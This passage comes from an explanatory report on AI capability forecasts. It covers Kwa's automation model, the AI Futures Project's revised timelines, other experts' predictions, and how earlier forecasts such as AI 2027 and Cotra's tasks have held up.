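where *X* is effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software), *H* is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* is how readily further gains turn into automation. To reach 99%, *X* has to be 99^(1/*v*) times *H*. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that *X* has to exceed *H* by a factor of somewhere between a thousand and 240 million.

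That range corresponds to a much narrower range of dates. Kwa estimates that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and chips 2.6-fold, for a combined growth rate of thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take less than three years and a 240-million-fold increase about seven and a half. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, while harder problems and slower growth in chips after 2029 hold it back. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

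Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, namely that automation never reaches 100% and that fast work on automated tasks can't make up for slow work on the rest. In most simulations, research output still rose by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

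That is a strong conclusion from a model that Kwa describes as about 15 hours' work with educated guesses. The formula assumes that every gain in effective computing power automates a further share of the remaining tasks. If judgement about research directions doesn't improve that way, the last few per cent of tasks could take much longer to automate than the formula implies, and under Amdahl's law those tasks determine most of the speed-up. The model does show that a forecaster can expect automated research by the early 2030s without assuming that time horizons will accelerate or that research judgement will suddenly improve.

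### The November revision

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development, although the group urges companies and governments to slow it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect lower figures. For example, if the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 40%.

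The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated recent trends. Extending the trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Anthropic's record of how far it has automated different research tasks points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. None of these three calculations allows for further acceleration from automation.

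They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those reached the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. The simulations that had also shown a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because their progress was accelerating less sharply.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic. If part of the recent gain was a one-off jump, several of the dates would be too early. The filtered simulations are also weak because the surviving runs are outliers from a model that had just failed. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, so large a speed-up had been very unlikely. An imminent intelligence explosion would explain the surprise, but a faulty model would explain it equally well. The group looked for faults in the model and reached no firm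 conclusion.

### Other forecasts from the autumn

That autumn, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance of human-level AGI by 2028 at 50%.

His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, or about 2028 to 2029. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five years. Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

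This test is fairer than the thought experiment about a model with only pre-Newtonian science, because by 1911 physicists had most of the measurements and mathematics that Einstein used. It would still be hard to run, since far less text survives from before 1911 and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer. It is also an odd test of human-level ability, because almost every human would fail it, so a system could fail and still be an AGI. Passing would be excellent evidence that a system can form new concepts.

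Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his debate with Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

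A forecaster can expect superintelligence soon without believing that the four capabilities are enough by themselves. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but maintains that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that new paradigms would probably follow soon after AI had automated research. Both forecasts resemble the seed reading, in which automated researchers supply what is missing.

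The table lists the main forecasts by event.

| Forecaster | Event | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI (four tests) | July–October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | July–October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Metaculus | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | July–October 2026 | Median 28 months |
| AI academics | Machines better at every task | 2023 | Median 2047 |
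| AI academics | Every occupation fully automatable | 2023 | Median 2116 |
| Expert panel | Most panellists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | February 2026 | Median 2032 |
| Lifland | Time from Automated Coder to ASI | December 2025 | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher, no slowdown | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
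| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, no slowdown | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |
| Legg | Human-level AGI | Held since 2001 | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human abilities | October 2026 | Two to three years |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, no slowdown | November 2026 | One in three within a year |
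| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any expert | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median 2040 |

### Why the forecasts differ

Differences in wording and timing explain some of the spread. The expert panel and Kwa made their forecasts before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. But Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event in the same month, so they must weigh the evidence differently. To move from 20% (odds of one to four) to 50% (even odds), Erdil would need evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. One or two surprising results could provide that, and Patel reports that neither man considered the gap huge.

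Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies a disagreement between Lifland and Erdil over how well benchmarks measure real progress. If skill at well-specified tasks carries over to messy work, rising scores mean that automated research is close. If it carries over only weakly, developers will have to train for each kind of work separately, and dates like 2040 look more reasonable.

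Forecasters also disagree about data. Lifland lengthened his timelines in December partly because the AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves at the same pace as algorithms, and that assumption might not hold where synthetic data is unreliable. Kokotajlo thought that models might make up for needing so many examples by learning from a fleet of deployed agents.

The date of 99% automation barely changed when Kwa varied how much of research progress comes from labour and how much from chips, because automated labour and chips were both growing quickly. The split matters more after full automation, when a company can multiply its researchers much faster than its chips. It would matter sooner if investment largely stopped. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architecture and nothing else worth spending money on.

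The last disagreement is about deployment. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Reed argues that such a system would lack the practice that most work requires. If Christiano is right, superintelligence could arrive within months of research being automated, before most companies had changed how they work. If Reed is right, its arrival depends on how quickly customers in thousands of trades adopt AI and report what goes wrong, and forecasts based on progress inside AI companies predict it too early.

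## How earlier predictions have held up

Many predictions from 2025 have now reached their deadlines. Some came from people who expected present methods to go very far, and others from people who thought those methods lacked something essential.

### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

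The scenario contains many numbers, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared with what happened. They express each result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest case,

pace = (time the scenario took to reach a level) / (time reality took to reach it).

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months rather than two, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

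Revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on a version of SWE-Bench rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the AI Futures Project's starting estimate was too high. It made that estimate before METR's trial found that programmers were slower with AI tools.

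Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, weighting each category equally. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the AI Futures Project didn't want to dominate the result. The grade for time horizons depends even more on the method. It is 104% against a typical run of the original model and 66% against the curve the group published, which contained an error.

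Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario predicted that coding agents would start to change programming while general assistants bungled tasks and struggled to find users, and both happened. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with the leader at most two months ahead of its American rivals instead of three to nine.

The multiplier can also roughly correct the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted range was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

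They have since raised their estimate of the pace. By July 2026, new data suggested about 75%, which would move the unadjusted range forward to between August 2027 and December 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Research speed-up had therefore gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months, although both assessments rest on uncertain estimates.

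The group's own forecasts moved a lot over the same period, getting later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median was November 2027, assuming companies went as fast as they could. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a date that moves two years in eight months can't be very precise.

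### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five fields. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. A review on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored all ten in mid-August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
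| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a game as good as an admired one | Not done |
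| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra first announced that the last prediction had failed, because agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, and counted the task as achieved in spirit. It has become much clearer since August that agents can do the mathematics, but the great length of the Riemann proof suggests that the critics were partly right about the writing.

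Cotra gave five of the ten tasks an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so the expected total was five. If successes came at an even rate, about three should have come by mid-August. AI had clearly managed two, or four counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which are doubtful cases. Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, which fits a count of four but not two. That judgment therefore depends on the doubtful cases and on Cotra's sense of how close the other tasks were.

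The differences between fields are more informative than the total. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, while progress in logistics roughly matched them. Cotra would expect to have heard if AI wedding planning worked, because companies have an obvious incentive to sell it. Cotra also picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

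Cotra's forecasts for 2025, also scored on Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI revenue, so the same forecaster can overestimate AI one year and underestimate it the next.

### Who was too slow

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the advances these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

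The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

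Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his forecasts were too low partly because he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to the older, slower trend. He says he also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when early scores tend to multiply, so that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

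AI companies' revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, the leading company brings in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or total economic output by now.

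### What the sceptics predicted

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) made some of the most specific sceptical predictions. It argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, because the models have learned a vast number of solutions and close variants of them but can't get far beyond these.

Several of the predictions have failed. Ruthenis expected agents to keep losing track on long tasks, with game-playing agents getting stuck in loops and coding agents failing on complex software. But in June 2026 Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, and models now complete some software tasks that take a person a working week. Ruthenis also expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to prove misleading or cherry-picked. OpenAI's October release is hard to dismiss on those grounds, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried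 and most results needed only one prompt.

Ruthenis was partly right about the gains from larger models. *A Bear Case* predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern. OpenAI's pretraining losses roughly matched this prediction until early 2026, but reinforcement learning still made the later models far more capable.

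The prediction that has held up best is that reinforcement learning would not carry over well to work that is hard to check. Current models do better at such work than Ruthenis probably expected, but they are still weakest at it, and the transfer experiments found much the same pattern.

Ruthenis made one major exception, which was that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. Ruthenis thought that was unlikely, and it hasn't quite happened, since OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried. But AI has advanced far enough in mathematics that, by Ruthenis's own reasoning, the remaining predictions deserve less confidence. The main one, that language models will be useful tools in the 2030s but not AGI, can't be scored yet.

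Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, while Ruthenis thought language models would never lead to AGI. Yet Ruthenis was more optimistic than Todd about FrontierMath, and mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025. This suggests that how well people predict test scores can have little to do with their views on AGI.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post from April 2025, called progress slow and incremental and gave models' weakness at ARC-AGI-2 as one reason for doubt. AI now does well on that test, so that reason no longer holds, though the date the post names is still three years away. If the earlier low scores were evidence that AGI was far away, the improvement is at least weak evidence that it is closer, although a sceptic can fairly reply that solving coloured puzzles doesn't make a system generally intelligent.

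### Why Patel changed sides

In November, Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay made the best-known case that models can't learn on the job, shortened his timeline for superintelligence. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

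Some of Patel's evidence comes from inside the companies, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The rest of his evidence comes from mathematics. Two years ago, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why models with so much knowledge never made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models now do this routinely in mathematics, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge.

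Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new ideas. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method improves models, even if nobody understands why. Patel also cites an AI researcher who argues that people could have invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) two years earlier, because much of what it needed already existed.

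That answer is good for improvements that researchers can measure, but less convincing for a method that has to get worse before it gets better, as Khurram Javed expects of continual learning. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. In a later discussion of objections, Patel suggested several measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also described a study he had funded, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures do. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which don't require AI researchers to be experts in other fields. But data for pretraining is different from practice at a job, so the study doesn't answer Reed's objection.

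Patel has not withdrawn his original objection. He points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. However, he no longer thinks AI has to learn on the job before it can automate AI research, so his objection is compatible with his new forecast.

### Which missing abilities have appeared

Critics have named many abilities that AI supposedly lacked. The table sorts the main ones by how much evidence there now is for each.

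| Ability | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solving open mathematical problems | Shown | Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of lesser results |
| Working out unfamiliar puzzles and games | Shown | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Finishing a long video game | Shown | *Pokémon Red* and *FireRed* |
| Completing long jobs | Partly shown | Week-long software tasks about half the time, but only 16% of freelance projects |
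| Seeing simple things reliably | Partly shown | 96–98% on easy questions in one try, but 86% when models had to be consistent |
| Judging what to try next in research | Partly shown | Claude matched or beat researchers' choices of next step in 64% of difficult cases, but rarely chooses the project |
| Learning lastingly from a few experiences | Not shown | Notes and transcripts help, but the models' weights don't change |
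| Organising an open-ended project with many people | Not shown | No known wedding |
| Opening up a new field of inquiry | Not shown | Too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains widely useful ideas |

A computer can check success in multimodality, reasoning, tool use and coding, but not in organising a wedding or opening up a new field. Sceptics badly underestimated how far AI would get in checkable work, but their prediction that this success would spread slowly to other work has been closer to right.

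### What the record proves

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that models won't pass some well-defined test for decades. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Suppose that in early 2025 someone thought three outcomes were equally likely: present methods would stall soon, they would master checkable work and stop there, or they would lead all the way to superintelligence. The mathematics results rule out the first, so the chance of the third rises from a third to a half. If models prove more theorems, that chance will stay at a half, because we would expect those proofs under either remaining outcome.

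None of the predictions scored so far tests the step from capable agents to superintelligence. Most concern test scores, money or particular tasks. The closest is the research speed-up predicted in *AI 2027*. The actual speed-up now seems to be ahead of that prediction, but progress can speed up for a while and then fade, as the earlier growth model showed.

Scores also depend on which predictions are chosen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. One that failed was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic has since said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, so there, at least, the prediction was wrong mainly about timing. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects failures, including I. J. Good's view that an ultraintelligent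 machine would probably appear before 2000 and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of human-level intelligence within eight years. Lists of failed forecasts favour sceptics and lists of barriers AI has overcome favour optimists, so neither shows how often each side is right.

Graders can also disagree about the same events. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested, from two agent benchmarks, that reaching the predicted scores might take twice as long as the scenario said. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% falls between these estimates, but they were grading their own predictions.

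The track records are also short. Many of the forecasts made over eighteen months concern the same burst of progress, so one surprise can make dozens of them wrong together. Longer forecasts can fail because of a single number. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's 2020 forecast of how much computing power advanced AI would need. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about four times as efficient and the second about 240 times.

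Some more specific predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted that by early 2027 there will be AI it compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this very unlikely, but said AI that powerful would probably arrive within ten years. If it doesn't arrive by early 2027, Anthropic will have been wrong about the date, but the claim that present methods lead to such AI could still be right.

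Even the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil, which Patel recorded in November, will produce only modest evidence. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Erdil gives 20%. If the explosion happens by then, the result favours Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1; otherwise, it favours Erdil's by 1.6 to 1.
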